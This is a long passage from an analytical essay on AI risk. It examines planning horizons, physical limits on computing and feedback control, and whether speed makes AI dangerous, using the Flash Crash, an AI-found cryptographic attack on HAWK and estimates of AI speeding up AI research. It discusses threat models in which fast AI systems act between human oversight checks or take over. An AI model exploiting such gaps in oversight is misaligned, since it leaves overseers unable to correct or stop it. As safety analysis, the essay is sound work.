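Carlsmith accepts several other grounds for pessimism. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may try and fail to give an AI only short-term goals. Someone could also turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, or find that training a long-term optimizer directly works better.

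He thinks AIs without long-term goals could do much useful safety research, such as finding bugs in code or running short experiments. But he expects people to train AIs with such goals anyway, since companies want profits next year as well as today. Even training an AI to be harmless pushes it toward long-term goals, because a developer wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade.

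Experience with language models suggests that strength and horizon are at least partly separable. Christiano noted that models trained only to predict the next word had gained a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. In a 2026 discussion with Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, another participant observed that models had acquired many human-like skills before becoming competent over long horizons. Ten years earlier, it had seemed plausible that these skills and long-horizon competence would arrive together, in which case today's AI might already be planning to kill us.

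Dai agreed that this was lucky. But the observation is about competence rather than goals, and models that can work on one task for more than ten hours have already closed part of the gap. Dai also worried about ways of losing the future that don't require an AI to plan better than people. People might build an enormously destructive technology, or AIs that are good at persuasion but bad at philosophy might lead people to adopt values they would otherwise reject.

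## Physical limits on how fast a machine can compute and act

How much an AI system can do in a one-hour episode depends on how fast it can compute and how fast it can affect the world, and physics limits both. The most fundamental limits on computing are far above what today's machines can reach, but heat, distance and the pace of the outside world already limit what they can do.

### The energy it takes to change state

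A computer works by moving from one state to another, and the new state has to be distinguishable from the old one, as a 1 is from a 0. In quantum mechanics two states are perfectly distinguishable if they are orthogonal, which means that a suitable measurement never confuses them. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system takes at least a time

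t ≥ h/(4E)

to reach a state orthogonal to its starting state. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. With one electronvolt, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, the minimum is about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Doubling the energy halves it.

In the proof, a quantum state is written as a combination of energy levels. Each level's contribution rotates like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy. The hands all start pointing the same way, and the state becomes orthogonal to its starting state only when the hands, weighted by how much each level contributes, cancel out. Margolus and Levitin use the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for x ≥ 0, where x is the angle a hand has turned. When the hands cancel, the weighted averages of cos x and sin x are both zero, so averaging the inequality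 gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, or t ≥ h/(4E), which is the theorem.

Mandelstam and Tamm had derived a similar bound in 1945 from the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits* that the spread can be enormous even when the average is modest, in which case the older bound allows almost any speed. A system has to obey both bounds, and an equal combination of the lowest energy level and one other level reaches both.

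That fastest system only alternates between two states. Running through a long sequence of different states takes at least twice as long per step, h/(2E), so an extra joule of energy adds at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the rate for single flips to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass were available as energy, the laptop would have 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), and the rate 4E/h would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

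Dividing the energy among more logic gates, the components that carry out the operations, does not raise this total. If N gates share the energy E equally, each can perform at most 4E/(hN) operations per second, which is 1/N of the limit for a single gate with all the energy. Together they can still perform at most 4E/h operations per second.

Whether a machine has many slow gates or a few fast ones still affects how soon it finishes a particular task. Many slow gates suit trying every setting of a lock, because no try depends on another, while a few fast gates suit a calculation in which each step needs the previous result.

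Real laptops fall far short of Lloyd's figure. Almost all of their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing, and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit.

### Jordan's counterexample

Lloyd's calculation counts the distinguishable states a system can pass through. This count limits computation only if every operation must produce a new distinguishable state, and Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that operations don't have to.

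Jordan's machine has a counter that records which step the computation has reached. The counter starts as a wave spread over a range of values about as wide as the whole computation, instead of holding one value at a time like an ordinary counter. As the wave moves, it overlaps heavily with its position a moment earlier, so it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations the computation contains.

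A wave that wide would start with part of the work already done and finish with part of it missing. Jordan therefore adds empty steps before and after the computation. In one example, a computation of G operations has 2G empty steps at each end, and if the result is read at the right moment, all G operations are complete with a probability of at least 88%. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order.

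Such a broad wave needs very little energy. The ratio of operations per second to energy grows in proportion to G, so it has no upper limit. This undermines the usual inference from Margolus and Levitin's theorem to a maximum computing speed, but it doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which limits how fast a system can reach a distinguishable state. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) still make that inference in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, but Jordan's result shows that it needs further assumptions.

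Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, and suggests assumptions that might rule it out, such as a cap on how strongly the machine's parts interact. With fixed interaction strengths, Jordan's first design gets slower as G grows, and the ratio rises only because the energy falls faster than the speed. Speeding the design up at a fixed energy requires interactions that grow stronger with G. Nobody knew in 2017 whether another design could avoid this, or whether machines of this kind could tolerate noise.

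The other assumption is a limit on how densely qubits (quantum bits) can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. If ρ qubits fit in a unit of volume and signals move at speed v, an operation on two neighbours takes at least about

1/(ρ^(1/3) × v)

If each atom holds one qubit, atoms are 0.2 nanometres apart and signals move at the speed of light, a signal takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbouring qubits. A cube of 10²⁴ such qubits would be only 2 centimetres wide, but an operation on two qubits chosen at random would typically take about 100 million times as long as one on neighbours.

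### Heat and distance

Heat limits real computers much sooner. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release some. Rolf Landauer later showed that only operations that destroy information have to. Reversing a bit destroys nothing, because a second reversal restores it. The operation AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, does destroy information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The lost information ends up in the surroundings as heat, at a minimum of

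kT ln 2

per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a 5-nanometre transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, more than 30,000 times the minimum.

Landauer's limit applies to energy, but it also limits speed when power or cooling is scarce. A one-kilowatt chip that uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation can perform 10¹⁹ operations per second. At Landauer's limit, the same power would allow about 3.5 × 10²³ erasures per second. If the ultimate laptop erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would give off about 4,000 times as much heat as the Sun.

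In principle a computer can avoid nearly all of this heat, since Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. In practice, correcting errors still produces heat, because the information about each error has to be moved out of the computer and erased. With one error per million operations, this produces as much heat as erasing about 0.00002 bits per operation. That amount is tiny but never reaches zero, so a longer computation always produces more heat.

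Distance also limits speed, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, and a reply takes as long again. The processor completes 400 million cycles during that round trip. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower.

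These limits affect language models because they write one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), an August announcement by the chip company Cerebras, reports that the model writes up to 750 tokens per second. This was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the fast mode of its Opus 4.8, which puts those two at roughly 70 and 150 tokens per second. In October, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet were aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second.

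If a model generates 3,000 tokens per second, each token takes a third of a millisecond, and light travels 100 kilometres in that time. If two parts of the model had to exchange a message and a reply for every token, they could be at most 50 kilometres apart. Separate copies can run anywhere, but adding copies doesn't speed up a single chain of reasoning. A model that generates tokens more slowly may still answer sooner if it needs fewer of them.

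### How much feedback control requires

A machine that acts on the world usually has to observe the results and correct for them. Engineers have worked out the minimum feedback it needs when small errors grow on their own, as they do when someone balances a pole.

Take a system whose error doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it. The controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in a range of width L. A message of R bits from a sensor can pick out one of 2ᴿ equal parts of that range, which narrows it to L/2ᴿ. The controller corrects for the middle of that part, and then whatever error remains doubles. The new width is

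2L/2ᴿ

If R averages less than 1 bit per step, the range keeps growing and the system eventually leaves any target region. At exactly 1 the range stays the same, and above 1 it shrinks.

Real systems also suffer new disturbances. If these add a width w at every step, then 1 bit is no longer enough, because the range grows by w each time. With more than 1 bit, the range settles at

w/(1 − 2¹⁻ᴿ)

which is about 15w at 1.1 bits per step, 2w at 2 bits and 1.3w at 3 bits. Keeping the system in a small target region therefore takes more feedback than keeping it in a large one. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the same holds more generally. The minimum rate for keeping a linear system stable at all does not depend on the noise, but the rate for a given standard of performance does.

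The general result is called the data-rate theorem. For a linear system with several independent kinds of error, the number of bits the controller needs per step is at least the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the errors' growth factors, leaving out errors that shrink by themselves. If one error doubles at each step and another quadruples, the controller needs at least 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

Nonlinear systems are harder. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that staying near a point, staying within a region and recovering from any starting position are fundamentally different problems in these systems, whereas similar methods handle all three in linear ones. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that when the growth rate of errors is not known exactly,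 the minimum data rate also depends on the size of that uncertainty.

*How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) applies the idea to sensors. If a sensor's observations carry less information than the minimum needed for stability, no controller, however intelligent, can keep the system stable with that sensor.

When a one-metre pole stands on end, a small lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so balancing it requires at least 5.5 bits of information per second. An 18-centimetre pencil falls faster and requires at least 13 bits per second.

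Delay also lets errors grow before the controller can respond. If an error doubles every 10 milliseconds and the controller is on the far side of the Earth, the error grows about 10,000-fold during the signal's 133-millisecond round trip. Few motors or valves could reverse an error that large, so a process this unstable needs a controller nearby.

#### Information gathered and disorder removed

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a limit that also covers systems without growing errors. They measure disorder as entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify a system's state. Their result is

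disorder removed with feedback ≤ most disorder removable without feedback + information gathered

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Acting without looking leaves the switch as uncertain as before, but a controller that looks first gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up on, which removes 1 bit of disorder.

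The same reasoning applies to the lock with twenty switches. If the switches are in random positions and a machine can only flip them, it has to observe at least 20 bits to be sure of opening the lock, even if it knows the combination. If something scrambles the switches every second, the machine has to observe at least 20 bits per second to keep resetting them.

A machine that can push each switch into a chosen position, whatever position it was in, needs no observations. It destroys the information about the old positions, so it must instead release the heat that Landauer's principle requires. The minimum amount of feedback therefore depends on which actions are available.

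Like relative entropy, this count of bits doesn't depend on the preference ordering, so a machine can remove 20 bits of disorder without opening the lock.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second for people

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

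Tasks that need little or no movement give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. The rates for all the tasks in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister consider the gap between the two rates unexplained.

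The estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that pressing a key harder adds nothing to the estimate because it doesn't change the text. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn. The estimate doesn't separately count the grip, muscle movements and small corrections by touch that carry out each turn.

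The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Sauerbrei said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, argue that the control of movement carries most of a person's information.

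The data-rate theorem supports them. A standing body is unstable, so it needs steady feedback to stay upright. People can type at full speed at a standing desk, so that feedback must come on top of the 10 bits per second.

Even for a single activity, the measured information rate depends on what the observer can predict. One study of 17 languages estimated that speech carries 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimated only 13 for English conversation, because it used a language model to account for what the speakers had already said. The number of bits measured for optimization similarly depends on a baseline.

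By a rough version of the typist's calculation, if a token is about three-quarters of a word, a model writing 750 tokens per second produces about 560 words, or 2,800 bits, per second, which is 280 times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister expected machines that think at kilobits per second to take over driving, after which people could redesign the roads for them. But the 280-fold figure measures only writing speed. The model doesn't necessarily make 280 times as many useful decisions, and much of what it writes may be predictable from its earlier text.

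### Waiting for the physical world

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. For example, a 100-day project might consist of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for cells to grow or parts to arrive. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so faster thinking can make it at most ten times faster.

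In general, if a fraction w of the original time is waiting and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
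| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, waiting makes up 92% of the time the 100-day project still takes. Doubling the speed of thinking from there would save less than half a day, while halving the waiting would save five days.

The calculation assumes the waiting time is fixed, but a fast thinker may be able to reduce it. If the 10 days consist of ten one-day experiments, running them all at once cuts the waiting to one day and raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. This works only if no experiment depends on the result of another. A good simulation might also replace some of the experiments, if someone has already collected the data to build it.

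A machine can also work on other projects while it waits. It might finish hundreds of projects in the time a person needs for one, even though each still takes at least 10 days. Waiting matters much more for some goals than for others. Writing a proof involves almost no waiting, while an oak takes about a century to reach full size, however quickly a forester decides where to plant it.

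## The view that speed is a danger in itself

An AI system may have to wait for cells to grow or parts to arrive, but a fast one can still keep acting while the people overseeing it sleep, hold meetings and read reports. Some writers therefore think speed is dangerous even in a system with shallow plans and ordinary judgement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, contrasts this with a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one.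 It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to land. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, so it would really seem more like 75 minutes.)

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a video to argue that speed is a danger in itself. When Critch described a particular way AI could go wrong, people tended to think of a way to avoid that scenario and stop worrying. Critch now begins with slow-motion footage of people who barely seem to move, then asks viewers to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world act ten million times faster than humans. The systems would experience ten million years, and people would seem to them about as active as plants.

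The figure of ten million comes from dividing the billion times a transistor can switch in a second by the hundred or so times a fast neuron fires. This compares components rather than thoughts, and a computer may need far more steps than a brain to complete a single thought. A commenter on *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* suggests that even if computers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at running its processes in parallel, they would still be 100 times faster overall. This is only a guess, but it is much closer than ten million to the 280-fold gap in writing speed between a fast language model and a typist.

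The argument still works if the system thinks only 100 times faster than people. A committee that meets once a week would give such a system nearly two years of thinking time between meetings. One of Critch's readers compared the situation to a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

### Acting between observations

The central claim is that a fast system can be dangerous even if it isn't clever. Suppose a program makes a damaging mistake once in every 1,000 actions, and its operators need ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it.

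| Speed of the program | Actions before it stops | Expected damaging mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 action per minute | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 action per second | 600 | 0.6 |
| 100 actions per second | 60,000 | 60 |

The program plans no further ahead in the last row than in the first, and its judgement is no better. The expected number of mistakes is the rate of action times the chance of a mistake per action times the operators' response time. Making the program 100 times faster therefore does as much harm as making the operators 100 times slower.

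A deliberate opponent benefits in the same way. It can try something, see it fail and try something else, all before the other side has reacted to the first attempt.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, fast trading programs helped push the US stock market down by several per cent within minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

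That afternoon a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and avoid holding large positions for long.

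The timings come from the report's executive summary, which *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces, and from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell what they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
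| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |

In those 14 seconds the high-frequency traders bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. They were passing the same contracts around, which created a lot of volume but almost no real demand. The fund's program didn't distinguish between the two, so its 9% rule would respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling about 2,400 more.

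By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting in the E-Mini market, less than 1% of the morning's level. At their pace over the previous 14 seconds, high-frequency traders could have traded that many contracts in about half a second.

An automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010). New buy orders could therefore build up without sellers immediately filling them, and no trades could push the price lower or add to the volume. Few people can rethink an investment in five seconds, so much of the response probably came from other programs and from traders who were already watching.

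The pause applied only to the E-Mini, and at about 2:45 buyers were also disappearing from the market for individual shares. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a government advisory committee concluded the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

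Speed's share of the blame is less clear. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. The fund's program, which tracked the market only minute by minute, started the crash.

The fund had sold the same number of contracts once before, over more than five hours, and the price did not collapse. The fund also took price and time into account in that sale, and the market was calmer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. It does suggest that buyers could have absorbed the later sale if they had had more time to arrive. The programs moved the whole market, and none of them needed to plan more than a few minutes ahead to do so.

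### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed system for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that resist quantum computers, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found, developed and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

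HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its secret key is hard to recover because the search for it takes exponentially more operations as the number of dimensions grows. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that lets an attacker search in far fewer dimensions. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that this reduces the work of breaking HAWK-512, one of the proposed sizes, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far too many to carry out, but they recovered a key for the small HAWK-256 version in a few hours on one server.

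Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to a timeline that the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen presented at a workshop (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* also records the withdrawal.

Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but this ratio doesn't measure how much faster the model thinks. The reviewers weren't working on HAWK around the clock, and several copies of the model worked in parallel. The copies also had a human supervisor, who was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

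There is better evidence that speed mattered. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. It applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and extra thinking time makes that sort of work possible. Human researchers were also close. Earlier in 2026, one team had published a related way to halve the dimension of a lattice problem. In June the team proposed another attack on HAWK, but that attack rested on a false assumption. Cong Ling, a member of the team, concluded that "humans are slower than AI".

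The model's judgement was far from perfect. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and the attack survived only because a second copy kept working on it. A fast group can recover from such mistakes more easily because it has time to return to an idea.

However, the models' speed was no use here until they became good enough at mathematics. Anthropic writes that a year earlier its language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, and those models already wrote much faster than people.

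### Objections to the argument from speed

Many plans have to wait for the physical world, which limits how much an AI gains by thinking faster. One of Critch's readers gave the example of a drone, which would need at least 10,000 times as much energy to move 100 times as fast, because energy grows with the square of speed. Existing drones could not do it. Another reader replied that a fast AI could instead talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention, and hire some of them to do physical work.

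Parallel work is probably harder than that reply implies, since people would still take days to deliver what the AI asked for. The two cases above, trading and codebreaking, happen almost entirely inside computers, where an action and its result may be milliseconds apart. They suggest a narrower claim, that speed is most dangerous in areas like these. Such areas now include much of banking, communication and software.

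A faster mind also isn't necessarily a better one. For a machine that guesses at random, Critch's factor of ten million would add only about 23 bits of optimization strength, one for each doubling. According to Anthropic, the new attack on HAWK-256 reduced the expected number of operations from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a difference of 26 bits. One good idea therefore helped more than a computer ten million times as fast would have. This is compatible with the speed argument, because the model's speed helped it find the idea sooner, but it means the danger depends on what the fast system does with its time.

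The most practical objection is that defenders can be fast too. CME's safeguard reacted within seconds because it was automatic. Saarinen used AI models to test the flawed June attack on HAWK, traced the problem to one false assumption, and published the finding ten days after the attack appeared. Even the attack that succeeded helped defenders, because it removed a weak system before anyone depended on it.

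Defenders can keep up in this way only if checking is fast. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. Mythos Preview also spent about a week devising an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green thinks checking is the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right.

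Repairs can be slower still, because replacing a cipher in millions of devices takes years. HAWK's designers could withdraw it overnight because nobody had deployed it. They had also known about the attack for weeks because Anthropic told them, which a hostile attacker would not have done.

A defender can also hand the response to a fast AI system. This shortens the response time, but people then have to trust a system they can't supervise from moment to moment, which is the problem they started with. Organizations that involve a person in every decision may lose out to competitors that don't.

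### How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, people also have less time to prepare for each new generation. This speedup has proved difficult to measure. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in February that experiments comparing work with and without AI are subject to selection effects. Some developers disliked working without AI so much that they avoided submitting tasks they might have to do that way, so the experiments probably exclude many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

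Surveys have a different weakness. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers' total output more than doubled if each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. In July, METR (2026) found the claims of faster progress credible but the size of the effect hard to judge. For example, tests of AI on research tasks often use simplified problems and have no human results for comparison.

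The most detailed estimate came in November, when METR published an investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It tracked an index that combines scores on many tests, and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

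METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The extra progress is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Applying the same 80% to the range from 1.1 to 2.9 would give anything from almost no effect to a factor of 2.5.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the 1.7 figure in their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed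 that threshold.

Sceptics can point to other explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores might have come from the company catching up with its rivals, or from an increase in computing power that it could not repeat. METR's study is stronger evidence than one jump because it covers a whole year, and METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But the public version leaves out the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders can't check it. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from many sceptics and from Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

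AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount, but how much is much less certain. The index consists mostly of tests with clear, checkable answers, and progress may be faster on these than on other work.

### Speed combined with a long horizon

Thinking 1.7 or even 100 times as fast adds little planning depth if an agent has to search exhaustively. With ten options at each step, looking one step further multiplies the work by ten. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast can therefore look only two steps further in the same time, and one that thinks 10,000 times as fast can look four steps further. Better search methods gain more depth from the same increase in speed.

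Speed probably helps a far-sighted agent more by letting it correct its plans. Suppose a year-long plan has twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of going as expected. If any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds 36% of the time. If the agent can repair nine out of ten failures before the next step is due, the plan succeeds 90% of the time.

The steps in this plan are about 18 days apart, so a planner that needs a month to work out each repair would be too late. One that thinks 100 times as fast would need about seven hours, so it could deal with most problems as they come up and wouldn't have to foresee them all at the start.

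This matters only if the agent's objective still gives weight to the result at the end of the year. Discounting applies per step, so a designer who makes the agent act faster must also raise its discount factor to keep the same horizon in calendar time. The agent can then think and act many more times before the same date.

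## The view that short-sighted steps can add up to long-range outcomes

A system that acts many times before a given date can change a lot by then, even if it never looks past its next action. Some people therefore think that a short planning horizon offers little protection. They argue that it doesn't limit how far into the future a system's effects reach, because processes that never look ahead can still produce distant and very improbable outcomes. The machine that opened its lock one click at a time is a small example.

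Few real processes have clicks that reliable, but several have something that does the same job.

### Natural selection

In natural selection, organisms vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. This process depends on how well variants reproduce now, not on what they might lead to later, so natural selection is a myopic optimizer.

Antibiotic resistance is a well-documented case. Many bacteria carry an enzyme that destroys penicillin but has little effect on a newer antibiotic, cefotaxime. Five particular mutations together make the bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to cefotaxime. If each mutation arises once in a billion cell divisions, all five would arise together about once in 10⁴⁵ divisions. But if selection keeps each mutation as it appears, about five billion divisions are enough, plus the time each mutant takes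 to spread.

This works only if each mutation helps when it appears. In 2006 the biologist Daniel Weinreich and colleagues examined the 120 orders in which the five mutations could occur. Only 18 of them increase resistance at every step. In the other 102, at least one mutation brings no benefit when it appears, although it is part of the best combination.

A fitness valley is a stretch of worse variants between a good variant and a better one. Selection can't move a population across a valley, because it makes a variant more common only if that variant has an advantage now. Bacteria partway across reproduce more slowly than their neighbours, and the better variant can't help them because it doesn't exist yet. Populations do sometimes cross by accident. A harmful mutation may survive by luck in a small population, two mutations may occur together, or the environment may change so that the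 valley disappears.

### Value functions as stored foresight

An agent can cross a valley while looking only one step ahead if it has a good value function. This function assigns each state the total discounted reward the agent can get from there if it acts as well as possible. The values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of R + γV(s′)

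Here R is the immediate reward for an action in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to.

For example, take five rooms in a row, A to E, with γ = 0.9. In rooms A to D, the agent can either take 2 points and end the episode, or move one room to the right for nothing. Entering E gives 10 points and ends the episode. Working backwards from E:

- V(D) = max(2, 10) = 10
- V(C) = max(2, 0.9 × 10) = 9
- V(B) = max(2, 0.9 × 9) = 8.1
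- V(A) = max(2, 0.9 × 8.1) = 7.29

A myopic agent in room A takes the 2 points. An agent with the value function also compares only its two immediate options, but it finds that moving right is worth 7.29, so it walks to E and collects 10. Although it plans only one step ahead, searching further would not improve its choices.

The agent has to learn these values first. Suppose it starts with every value at zero and applies Bellman's equation to all the rooms at once, round after round.

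| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Information about the 10 points moves back one room per round. After two rounds, an agent in A that looks one step ahead still quits, because B's value of 2 is discounted to only 1.8. An agent that looks two steps ahead reaches C's value of 9 and continues. Deeper search can therefore make up for a value function that is still inaccurate.

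*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots. A robot was trained to reach a goal through openings in two rotating walls. Whenever its learned policy chose an action that might end in a collision, a planner took over. The planner added up the rewards for the next few steps and used the robot's learned value function to estimate the rewards after that.

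The robot did much worse with a lookahead of one step than with five. Lookaheads of five and nine steps eventually gave the same performance, although the robot reached it sooner with nine. One step would have been enough with an exact value function, so the learned values were probably too inaccurate, especially early in training. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that, with a thorough enough search, the loss from planning only n steps ahead shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.59 for five steps and 0.39 for nine. The computation needed for the search grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers compared the three lookaheads in only one environment, so other environments may need a quite different depth.

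A value function also reflects the world in which the agent learned it. If someone moves the 10 points from E to another building, the agent will keep walking to E until it learns new values.

### Systems that change their own inputs

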